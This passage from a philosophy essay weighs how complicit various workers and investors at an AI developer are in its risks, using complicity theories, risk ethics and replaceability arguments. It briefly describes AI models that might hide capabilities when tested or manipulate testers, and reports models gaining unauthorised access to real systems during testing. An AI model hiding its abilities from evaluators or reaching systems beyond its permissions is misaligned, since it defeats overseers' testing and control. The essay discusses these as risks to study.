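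Suppose the badness of the wrong is 0.9. Shared purpose is harder to score because the company doesn't want to kill anyone. If the relevant purpose is harm, everyone scores zero. But if it is to build ever more powerful models despite the danger, Daniel shares it to some extent and scores, say, 0.5. Walter scores zero because he only wants to earn a living and look after his wife.

Daniel: (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.504 + 0.4 = 0.904

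Walter: (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.036

By this calculation, Daniel is about 25 times as blameworthy as Walter. The order is plausible, but the exact ratio means little, because Lepora and Goodin only rank degrees of shared purpose as more or less.

Averaging the parts of contribution is also questionable. Walter gets five-sixths of his contribution score just from cooking every day. Lawford-Smith similarly expects shoppers to score highly on contribution because they shop repeatedly and usually can't undo the effect, even though she thinks their purchases are seldom if ever central to labour injustice. Katz applies the same scheme but finds a shopper's contribution tiny, noting that Lepora and Goodin reduce it as more people contribute and as more choices by others come in between. Katz's result is more believable. If Walter adds almost nothing to the danger each day, a year of work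 adds about 250 times that amount, which may still be very little.

Shared purpose causes a different problem, because the formula doesn't multiply it by the badness of the wrong. If badness fell from 0.9 to 0.1, Daniel's score would fall only by half, to 0.456, and most of his remaining blame would come from sharing the aims of a company that did little wrong. It would make more sense to multiply shared purpose by badness too.

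Lepora and Goodin's formula also overlaps with the other considerations that determine a reasonable effort. DeGrazia listed complicity, severity and difficulty separately, but the formula already includes severity, as badness, and part of difficulty, as voluntariness. If we used the whole formula to measure complicity, we would count Walter's need for insurance twice, once as making him less complicit and again as making it harder for him to leave. For the duty of non-support, it is better to measure complicity by contribution, knowledge and shared purpose, and to consider severity and difficulty separately. Lawford-Smith also points out that Lepora and Goodin do not say what complicit people are obliged to do.

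### The Catholic doctrine of cooperation

Catholic theologians have long distinguished degrees of complicity. Farrell (2019), in *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?*, traces the standard version of their doctrine to the eighteenth-century saint Alphonsus Liguori. The doctrine distinguishes formal cooperation, in which the helper wills the wrong, from material cooperation, in which he does not. A taxi driver cooperates materially if he takes customers to a bank, waits outside and then finds himself driving them away from a robbery. Formal cooperation is always wrong. Material cooperation is permissible if the helper has a good enough reason, and the reason must be better if the wrong is more serious or the help is closer to it.

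A person can will a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's ultimate aim. In Farrell's example, a car executive orders his staff to install devices that cheat emissions tests. A subordinate dislikes the order but obeys because she fears losing her job. She cooperates formally because she, like the executive, intends the devices to be installed. The sales staff cooperate only materially, since selling the cars is a different act from installing the devices.

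Whether Daniel cooperates formally depends on what the company does wrong. If it is wrong to train such powerful models at all, he intends the wrongful act, and no salary or good cause could justify his staying. But if the company is wrong only to train them without enough precautions, he may be cooperating only materially, provided that he doesn't choose to leave the precautions out. He could then weigh his reasons for staying. The doctrine is stricter than DeGrazia's rule in the first case and quite similar to it in the second.

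Theologians also distinguish proximate from remote cooperation, and they usually judge remote help more leniently. Farrell draws on Thomas Aquinas to show why counting the steps between the helper and the wrong can mislead. An architect may never visit the building site, yet she contributes more to the house than a carpenter, because he is carrying out her design. By the same reasoning, a research director who chooses what to train may be more deeply involved than the engineers who run the code. Lepora and Goodin get a similar result by scoring the planning role separately from proximity.

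Albino Barrera, a Dominican priest and ethicist, argued in 2011 that the doctrine fails when harm accumulates from many small, uncoordinated acts. For instance, millions of people who borrow too much can weaken a currency, even though no single borrower does. According to Farrell, Barrera adapted Kutz's idea of participation to explain why each of them is responsible. Barrera thought that people who use markets implicitly intend the resulting harms, because they know roughly how markets work and intend to profit from them. He called complicity "hard" if people could avoid the harm and "soft" if they could not, and thought that even soft complicity gives them a duty to help those who suffer.

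Farrell replies that this makes everyone equally responsible, including people whose own dealings are decent. He also thinks the distinction between hard and soft complicity is just a new name for the old requirement of a good enough reason. On his view, people are responsible only for harms they can foresee and avoid. If you light a candle to read by and someone uses it to light dynamite, you did no wrong by lighting the candle, though you must stop him if you see him do it. Farrell thinks that people, complicit or not, should help the victims of markets out of solidarity.

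This answer works well for shoppers, who can't trace the history of everything they buy. It is less convincing when people can foresee the total harm but each contributes very little. Joyce can look up which companies her fund owns, and her scheme offers an alternative. By Farrell's test, if she can foresee that her money supports wrongdoing, she needs a good enough reason to leave it there. He leaves room for the alternative's higher charges to be such a reason, because her contribution is so remote. But this reasoning depends on how little she contributes, which is what Barrera wanted the doctrine to explain.

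Williams (2018), in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, explains complicity in such harms without relying on causation. Writing mainly about climate change, he argues that people give moral support to harmful practices by going along with them, even if their actions make no noticeable difference. He grants that some people are more culpable than others and doubts that guilt is the right word for most of them. On this view, Joyce may be complicit even if her shares do nothing for the developer. But if taking part in ordinary economic life is enough to make someone complicit, she would remain complicit after changing funds, so this view gives her little help in deciding whether to change.

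Criminal law sets a more definite threshold. International criminal tribunals have generally asked whether someone knowingly gave help that had a substantial effect on a crime. National laws differ on what the helper must know or intend. When Kutz wrote in 2007, English law required only that accomplices know they are helping, while the dominant American rule required that they act with the purpose of helping the crime succeed. If training the company's models were a crime, Daniel would risk conviction under either rule, while Walter and Joyce could probably argue that their help had no substantial effect. Ingrid, the safety researcher, might be guilty under the English rule but not the American one.

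### Ranking the five people

Only Lepora and Goodin offer a way of measuring complicity. Under the other accounts, we can rank people by what each account treats as essential: how much they contribute, how fully they take part in the company's project, or how closely they cooperate.

Lepora and Goodin's formula requires scores for the other three people. Constance scores 0.7 for responsibility. The company badly needed her money, but that was years ago, so she scores 0.4 for contribution. She wants the company to grow, so she scores 0.5 for shared purpose. Ingrid understands the danger as well as anyone, so she scores 0.8 for responsibility. Her tests help the company sell its models, but she doesn't build them, so she scores 0.4 for contribution. She doesn't care about the company's commercial aims, so she scores zero for shared purpose. Joyce scores 0.1 each for responsibility and contribution,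 and zero for shared purpose.

The table gives each person's rank, with 1 for the most complicit. The Catholic column assumes that training the models is wrong in itself.

| | Causal contribution | Lepora and Goodin's score | Taking part in a joint project | Catholic doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 1 | 1 (0.904) | 1 | 1 or 2, formal |
| Constance | 2 | 2 (0.602) | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2, formal |
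| Ingrid | 3 | 3 (0.288) | 2 or 3 | 3, material |
| Walter | 4 | 4 (0.036) | 4 | 4, material |
| Joyce | 5, or not complicit | 5 (0.009) | Not complicit | 5, material |

All four accounts put Daniel at or near the top and Walter and Joyce at the bottom. So people can agree that Daniel has more reason to leave than Walter without first settling what complicity is. Their agreement also counts against the idea that everyone who takes the company's money is equally guilty.

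Joyce's position is the least certain. Her money goes to other investors, so she is complicit on Gardner's account only if holding the shares helps the company. She also doesn't take part in a joint project. Katz argues that shoppers don't share a retailer's goals just by buying a dress, and Joyce has even less to do with the developer. She wants a pension and would be equally happy if the money came from another industry.

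Walter is a harder case for Kutz's account. Katz takes it to imply that all of a company's employees bear some responsibility for foreseeable wrongs that result from pursuing its goals, though some may bear more than others. Walter's job is to feed the staff so that they can work, which probably makes him a participant, even if he rarely thinks about AI. Someone who bases complicity on contribution can treat his involvement as trivial, but Kutz bases it on participation, so he has to count Walter as a participant and then explain why his part matters less than Daniel's.

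Constance and Ingrid are in the middle, and their order depends on how much purposes matter. If shared purpose didn't count, Constance would score 0.252 and Ingrid 0.288, so Ingrid would be slightly more complicit. Constance might also move above Daniel on a purely causal account if the company would have failed without her money, because she helped to ensure that there was a company for him to join.

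### A safety researcher who rejects the company's aims

Ingrid might say that she has no interest in selling models and would be glad if the company trained them more slowly. According to Lepora and Goodin, this makes her less blameworthy but doesn't clear her, because it removes only the second part of the formula. She still knows that the sales staff show her results to customers, and she still scores eight times as much as Walter. Kutz's account is no more lenient, since the reluctant airman also took part in the raid.

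The Catholic doctrine is more favourable to her. Testing whether a model deceives its users is a good thing, so she cooperates only materially, and lowering the risk of a catastrophe is a weighty reason to cooperate. But if her managers asked her to describe an alarming result as minor so that they could release a model, and she did it to keep her job, she would intend the deception herself, and her cooperation would be formal.

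Ingrid's work could also stop serving its purpose even if she did nothing differently. Williams observes that doing one's job in a decent institution supports a worthwhile purpose, but can become complicity when others betray that purpose. If the company stopped fixing the faults she found and used her reports only to reassure customers, the same careful tests would help it take risks.

Gardner disagrees with Lepora and Goodin about whether she is complicit if she prevents more harm than she contributes to. Lepora and Goodin would say that she remains complicit in a lesser evil. Reagle quotes their view that it is better to admit this than to claim that one has done no wrong because one's intentions are pure. Gardner would let her justify her help before deciding whether to call her an accomplice, so she might not be complicit. On Lepora and Goodin's view, she would still have a reason to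 look for ways to do the same good while helping the company less, perhaps at the government institute if it gained earlier access to the models.

Gardner adds that people can justify a contribution by the worse wrongs it prevented only if they contributed in order to prevent them. Ingrid meets this condition if she stays because she thinks her tests make a catastrophe less likely. If she stays for the salary and thinks about the catastrophe only when friends question her job, she can't justify her contribution by the harm she prevents, even if she prevents a great deal.

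## When the harm is a risk

The comparison of the five people's complicity assumed that the San Francisco developer does wrong by exposing everyone to a serious and unnecessary risk of death. If that assumption is wrong, the five are complicit at most in the harms that AI has already done. An executive at the company might well reject the assumption, since AI has not caused an extinction and may never cause one.

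People can do wrong by taking a risk even if the bad outcome never happens. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, holds it to the head of a sleeping friend and pulls the trigger for fun. The chamber is empty, and the friend never finds out. Philosophers call this a pure risk, and some argue that it is wrong because exposure to risk is itself a harm, or because it interferes with the friend's autonomy. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, object to both explanations. They observe that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, and that this seems true whatever makes the act wrong. If so, critics of AI developers don't have to show that a chance of extinction has already harmed anyone.

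However, every driver risks killing a pedestrian, so a right against all risk would forbid most of ordinary life. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two ways to avoid this conclusion and finds serious practical problems with both. The first is to count only risks above some threshold as violations of rights. The second is to let people infringe rights if they pay compensation, but after an extinction there would be nobody to pay or receive it. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to relevant risks without sufficient reason, and a limited right to do things that put others at risk. On this view, whether an AI developer acts wrongly depends on how large the risk is and why the developer is taking it.

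### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with his two closest relatives. A bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the impatient driver suggests jumping the gap. This would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four of them. The passenger would obviously refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Both want to do something useful that might end in disaster.

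Häggström recognises three differences. The example stipulates the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. AI could also do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could kill eight billion people instead of four. Finally, the driver asks his passengers first. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has.

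He is right about consent, but the unknown probability could turn out to be much lower than 1 percent. That uncertainty is a reason for restraint only if people who impose a risk have to show that it is small. Häggström thinks they do, and he doubts that AI developers can show this by testing their models. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might realise it is being tested and hide what it can do. Testing could also be dangerous, because a model skilled at manipulation could manipulate the staff who test it. These problems make good test results less reassuring, though they don't show that the risk is high.

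Since nobody can avoid all risk, there must be some chance of extinction that is small enough to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter". He put his own at 2 percent, because he hopes AI could save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't state his own figure, but he thinks the current risk is in double digits, far above what he would accept.

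He also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release had an independent 2 percent chance of killing everyone, 35 releases would be more likely than not to cause human extinction. So Daniel, the capabilities researcher, can't defend his work by pointing out that the next model is probably safe. He has to consider the whole series of models he is helping to build.

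### What the benefits could justify

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, it might keep their yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that it kills everyone immediately instead. Building it increases life expectancy if

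(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 percent.

This calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom assumes that waiting makes it safer, he often finds that some delay is best, though usually less than ten years. He also counts only people who are already alive. In an online discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he replied to critics that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. Other models support much smaller gambles. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that risks of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, which surprised its writer.

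A patient who has risky surgery usually chooses it for herself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent and leaves out much of what people care about, such as future generations. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He doesn't require unanimity, because no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. Developers haven't obtained majority consent, and even if they did, many people would be exposed to a risk they had voted against.

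People also have different amounts to gain. Bostrom acknowledges that those who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon. To adapt his calculation, suppose superintelligence would give everyone 20 extra years if it went well, and that Walter's wife, who needs dialysis, has five years left. Her life expectancy would rise as long as the chance of extinction was below 80 percent. For a pupil at Joyce's school with 70 years left, the limit would be 22 percent. If we look only at the average, we miss that the company would be gambling with the pupil's life partly for other people's benefit.

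Bostrom's argument does show that a 1 percent risk of extinction, unlike a 1 percent risk in the taxi case, is not obviously too high, because the benefits could be enormous. But those benefits don't justify danger that more careful development would avoid. A company that hurries without sufficient reason, and without the consent of the people it endangers, acts wrongly unless the risk is tiny.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

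Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave estimates and reasons, read each other's anonymous answers, and could then revise their own. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts estimated how likely each kind they knew about was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

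The experts' average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With practical and cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12 percent, but none of the 24 estimates fell below 5 percent.

A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, so these percentages are not estimates of extinction. We also can't add them together, since a single disaster could fall under several of the 24 headings. Saeri and colleagues stress that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. The survey therefore doesn't support Daniel's 10 percent chance that AI will kill nearly everyone, but it suggests that even a worker who dismisses extinction should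 worry about very serious harm within a few years.

In September 2026, Hubinger estimated the risk of extinction from future models, not existing ones, at above 10 percent within a decade. Financial Express points out that this was his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Other well-known estimates are similar, but they don't all cover the same outcome. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. The article adds that when AI researchers say 10 percent, they may mean they are hugely uncertain. An airline can work out how often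 engines fail by counting failures, but nobody can do this for superintelligence. The exact number is therefore unreliable, but that is no reason to think the risk is small.

The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the warnings were "PR and marketing" by companies preparing to sell shares to the public, PinkNews reports. Coxon denied this. In his resignation post, quoted by Axios, he wrote that executives soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. He at least was probably sincere, since he gave up unvested shares to leave.

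In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues examined in detail whether models that Anthropic had released by the summer of 2025 might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Hubinger was one of the report's internal reviewers. Its conclusion is consistent with his warning, because he expects later models to be far more capable.

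Some estimates of the risk from future models are also low. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3 percent. Tournament estimates for a catastrophe by 2030, defined as around 800 million deaths, ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell goes further and calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She doesn't believe a superintelligent system would disregard human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) quote her in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and assess three common sceptical arguments. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They find little evidence for this, and even if it were true, it wouldn't make extinction less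 likely. Another is that people would have many opportunities to intervene before a catastrophe. Such opportunities would make extinction less likely, but how much less depends on whether people would recognise the danger in time, which is why Häggström's doubts about testing are important.

Informed people disagree about whether superintelligence is coming soon, whether it would care about us, and whether we could stop it if it didn't. Their estimates of the chance of extinction within a decade range from a small fraction of 1 percent to well over 10 percent. There is also no agreed limit on acceptable risk to compare these estimates with. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk management systems would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define acceptable risk for advanced AI as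 an unsolved problem.

### How to measure severity

The duty of non-support is more demanding when the harm is more severe. If the harm is uncertain, we could measure its severity by the expected harm, the worst case, or the harm already done.

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks we should take this very seriously, but he doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms can lead to strange conclusions. Bostrom estimates that 10 million billion people might live in the future. If we count them too, the same one-in-a-million chance amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. By this reasoning, people could hardly justify crossing the street, because doing so has some minute chance of starting a chain of events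 that ends in global disaster.

Two hypothetical companies show how the measures can conflict. Alder trains very powerful models and takes great care over them. Birch sells automated control systems to hospitals and power stations, and faults in those systems have already killed 300 people.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths so far | 2 | 300 |
| Deaths in the worst case | 8 billion | 100,000 |
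| Probability of the worst case | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Alder is more dangerous in the worst case, but Birch is more dangerous by expected deaths or deaths so far. The ranking by expected deaths depends on a more precise estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe than anyone can make. If Alder's probability were two in a million, its expected deaths would be 16,000, which is more than Birch's.

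Expected harm is still the best starting point for deciding whether to support a company. Judging by the worst case ignores probability and would rule out almost everything. Harm already done is the most certain, but resigning or selling shares can't undo it, so it matters mainly as evidence of what the company will do next. For instance, Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after the company had deliberately switched off their usual safeguards for testing, and that badly configured test environments contributed. Even if the damage was small, the incidents show that a careful company can lose track of what its models can reach.

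Present harms may also grow into a catastrophe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and concentrated power could worsen one another until together they caused or amounted to a catastrophe. He argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. But if he is right, Joyce can't assume that harms like the faked photographs at her school will stay small just because she rejects stories about superintelligence.

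Daniel can't appeal to the puzzle about tiny probabilities, because he doesn't think the probability is tiny. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Even if his company is responsible for only a thousandth of the danger, its share is 800,000 expected deaths.

### Complicity in a risk

Even if AI never kills anyone else, and Daniel is therefore not complicit in a catastrophe, he could still be complicit in a risk. The risk researcher Jerry Busby (2008) developed this idea in *Analyzing Complicity in Risk*. People are complicit in a risk if they are involved in producing it, though not as the main agents, and somebody does wrong by imposing it. This kind of complicity doesn't depend on whether the harm occurs. It also fits Gardner's strict view that someone who tries to help and fails is not an accomplice, because Daniel's help has succeeded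 once it increases the danger.

Busby distinguished complicity in a risk from the risk of complicity. A passenger who boards a boat knowing the obvious dangers is already complicit in them to a small degree. If she might get drunk later and endanger everyone, she only risks becoming complicit in that danger. Similarly, an academic who publishes a harmless technique risks becoming complicit if a reckless company uses it. Daniel is already complicit in a risk, because he is helping to build the models he fears.

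Busby listed five grounds for complicity in a risk, roughly from strongest to weakest: causing it, choosing to be involved, consenting to it, benefiting from it, and belonging to the group that produces it. Knowledge and freedom of action make people more complicit. Someone who has to take a ferry to work is less complicit in its dangers than someone who could have driven. Daniel knowingly adds to the risk and has other jobs to choose from. Walter benefits and belongs to the company, but he has no other job to go to until the hospital kitchen has a vacancy, so he is more like the commuter who has to take the ferry.

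Busby was mainly interested in people who are complicit in the risks they face. He studied the hazards of passenger boats and considered how passengers add to them by crowding, drinking or ignoring the crew. He thought the case for spending money to protect people is weaker when they are complicit.

An AI developer might say the same about the public, since many people enjoy using chatbots and pay for them. But Busby thought consent counts for much less if it is indirect or uninformed, and that benefiting people is a very weak justification for a risk they don't know about. A pupil who asks a chatbot to check her essay hasn't agreed to a chance of extinction, and people who never use AI face the same danger. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged users and the public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them.

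Busby meant his list to make people think about their involvement, and he opposed turning it into a formula. So we can't use it to work out exactly how complicit Daniel is, but it does explain how he can be complicit before anything has gone wrong.

### Workers who think the risk is small

Suppose Daniel has a colleague, Martin, who does the same work but puts the chance of extinction at one in 100,000. Martin has thought about it and finds Mitchell's view convincing. If Martin is mistaken, is his work wrong but excused, or not wrong at all?

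The answer depends partly on whether the facts or the evidence determine right and wrong. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely but, as Häggström notes, they admitted in their report that more work was highly desirable. We now know it could not have happened. If only the facts mattered, nobody could criticise the physicists for taking that risk, however little they had checked. The man with the revolver would also have done nothing wrong, because the chamber was empty. Both conclusions are hard to believe, so we should judge risks by the evidence.

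If the evidence that Martin has, or ought to have, supports his low estimate, he does no wrong by helping to impose the risk. If a catastrophe happens anyway, he will have contributed to it but will not be to blame.

But the company may have better evidence than Martin does. Suppose its executives have seen alarming test results and hidden them from the staff. The company is then wrongly imposing a serious risk, and Martin is helping it, but he has an excuse. If he found out, he would have to reconsider his job, and any colleague who knew about the results would have a strong reason to tell him.

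Martin has no such excuse if he could easily have discovered the danger. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue that people who build AI are responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they didn't. Trusilo and Danks mainly discuss civilian AI that people use in wars, and think developers can reduce their responsibility by testing for such uses and monitoring them. Busby similarly thought that ignorance reduces people's complicity, but reduces it less if they chose not to know.

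How much people should find out depends on how bad the harm could be, how much they contribute to it and how easily they can investigate. Joyce may have done enough if she reads what her pension scheme says about its funds and a few good articles about AI. Martin should do much more. He can study his company's risk reports, ask safety researchers like Ingrid which results would frighten them, and look for the best arguments against his own view. He should also remember that his salary gives him a motive to feel reassured. He can stop once further reading is unlikely to affect what he ought to do.

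Even after all this, Martin will know that some well-informed people disagree with him. Suppose he is 90 percent confident in his own estimate and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Hubinger's figure is the right one. Taking Hubinger's figure as exactly 10 percent, the overall risk is

(0.9 × 0.00001) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.010009

This is about 1 percent, a thousand times Martin's original estimate and the same as the risk in the taxi. Disagreement has much less effect on Daniel's estimate. If he gave equal weight to Martin's estimate and his own, his figure would fall only by half, from 10 percent to 5 percent.

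High estimates have a lot of influence, but Martin only has to give weight to those from people who have relevant knowledge and good arguments. A crank can't sway him just by naming a large number. Martin might also study Hubinger's arguments and conclude that there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that Hubinger is right. The overall risk would then be about one in 9,000. So Martin can reasonably keep a low estimate, but only if he thinks the pessimists are very unlikely to be right, rather than just probably wrong.

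Martin may also be unsure about the ethics. Suppose he accepts that the risk is 1 percent. He thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the benefits justify it and a 40 percent chance that imposing it without people's consent is gravely wrong. He could act on the view he finds more likely, but that would ignore how serious a wrong he might be doing. He could instead give each view influence in proportion to how plausible he finds it, as if the views were parties in a parliament.

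If the view that favours AI merely permits Martin to work on it, he can leave and avoid any chance of doing wrong. But that view might instead imply that leaving is a mistake, because slower progress means later cures. Ingrid has an even better reason to doubt that leaving is the safe choice, since she believes her work makes a catastrophe less likely. There is also no agreed way to compare how wrong an act is on one moral view with how wrong it is on another. Martin therefore doesn't have to avoid everything that might be wrong. But if he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that he is helping to wrong eight billion people, he has some reason to leave even though he thinks he is probably in the right.

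## Whether one person's support makes a difference

Daniel and Martin might both come to think that their company wrongly endangers everyone and still see no point in leaving. If the company filled either man's job within a few months, its next model would come out at about the same time as if he had stayed, and his leaving would have protected nobody. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would supply the same labour or capital if a person withdrew. It is the most damaging objection to the duty of non-support, because a worker can raise it while admitting that the industry does wrong and that he helps.

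### George and the man who would replace him

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with poor health and small children. George can't find a job, so his wife supports the family, and the strain affects them all. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on the work whatever he does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples who will pursue the research more eagerly.

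A utilitarian, who judges acts only by how much good or bad comes of them, would have to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. He thought utilitarianism made George as responsible for the other man's actions as for his own, and required him to give up his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans made that useful. But Williams didn't think people should always act on their convictions. In a companion case, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives and offers to free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

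George is in a better position than Daniel in one way, because he is refusing work he has always opposed, while Daniel already does work that he thinks could end in disaster. An appeal to integrity would make Daniel ask whether his job fits his beliefs. It would not help Martin, who had no objection to the work until recently. The colleague's warning also applies to Daniel, because his replacement might be as untroubled by the work as Martin used to be.

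William MacAskill defended the colleague's side in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that many people could do more good by earning a lot and giving it away than by working for a charity. Some lucrative jobs do harm, but he replied that the employer would usually fill the post anyway. On his view, the difference a person makes is the gap between what they do in the job and what the next candidate would do. If Daniel is 3 percent more productive than the next candidate, only that 3 percent is due to him.

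However, a job market seldom replaces anyone completely. When a researcher leaves the industry, companies have one fewer qualified person to hire. They offer slightly higher pay, which attracts someone new but also makes them fill slightly fewer posts. Suppose that when pay rises by 1 percent, the number of qualified people who want the work rises by s percent and the number companies want to hire falls by d percent. For each person who leaves, total employment falls by

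d ÷ (d + s)

If d is 1 and s is 2, the industry loses a third of a researcher. If the skill is so rare that s is only 0.5, it loses two-thirds of one. Plenty of people can cook, so s might be 10 for Walter's job, and the industry would lose only an eleventh of a cook. Daniel is therefore probably harder to replace than Walter, but if he moves to the rival developer, the industry loses nobody.

### Small effects and thresholds

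Some people doubt that they make a difference because their contribution is so small. Jonathan Glover answered them in 1975 with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred unarmed men are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one man's lunch. On the next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now every bandit can say that nobody would notice what he took. Glover found this excuse absurd and proposed counting an effect too small to notice as a fraction of a noticeable harm. On that view, a bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred men is no better than one who steals a whole lunch.

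Shelly Kagan's argument concerns harms that happen in steps. As Lawford-Smith explains in *Unethical Consumption and Obligations to Signal*, a shop may reorder T-shirts from a sweatshop only after it has sold a certain number. Most purchases then change nothing, but one triggers a new order, and no customer knows whether it will be hers. If the shop orders 500 shirts at a time, she has a 1 in 500 chance of causing 500 shirts to be made, so on average her purchase causes one shirt to be made.

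This arithmetic may not describe real shops, where long supply chains might absorb a single purchase, so that nobody can expect it to affect how much a factory produces. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson points out that the purchase then wouldn't affect the factory's profits either. A shopper who makes no difference to the harm therefore can't be blamed for enriching the people who cause it.

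Daniel works inside the company, so no supply chain cushions the effect of his work. One week he may find an error that would have held up training for a month, and he can't know in advance which week that will be. The queue of applicants protects the company from the effects of losing him, much as unsold stock protects a factory, but only if his replacement would have found the error too.

Replacement also differs from a case in which several people actually contribute. Katz imagines ten thousand strangers who each hit a man called Chen with a rock, when ten rocks would have been enough to kill him. He thinks every one of them wrongfully helps to cause the death, even though none makes a difference to it. If Daniel trains the model, its dangers come partly from his work, while the researcher who would have replaced him has contributed nothing.

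Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), explained how people can do wrong without individually making a difference. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can say the man would have died anyway. Parfit thought an act could still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. But for benefits that people can only produce as a group, he held that each person ought to play her part if she believes enough others will play theirs. Thousands of researchers would have to refuse before AI development stopped, and Daniel has no reason to think they are about to.

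### Two ways to count one worker's share

We can try to quantify Daniel's responsibility by dividing the expected deaths among the workers involved. He estimates a 10 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people, and we can assume that 10,000 workers bear all the responsibility equally.

0.1 × 8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 80,000 expected deaths each

The figure of 10,000 workers is a guess. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). So 10,000 is too low for all employees at every developer, though it might be about right for technical staff. If there were 40,000 workers, the share would be 20,000.

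Parfit rejected this way of counting. In his example, a flood has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise them to safety. If you join three others, your equal share of the rescue is 25 lives. But a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. Anyone who counts equal shares will stay on the platform and let those ten people die, even though all 110 would survive if you left.

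The fifth rescuer is a replacement, so the example applies directly to jobs. Dividing the expected deaths equally also assigns Walter 80,000, the same number as Daniel. And if the industry hired another 10,000 cooks, Daniel's share would fall by half, even though neither the danger nor his work had changed.

The alternative is to ask what would happen if Daniel left. We can start with a recent delay at Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

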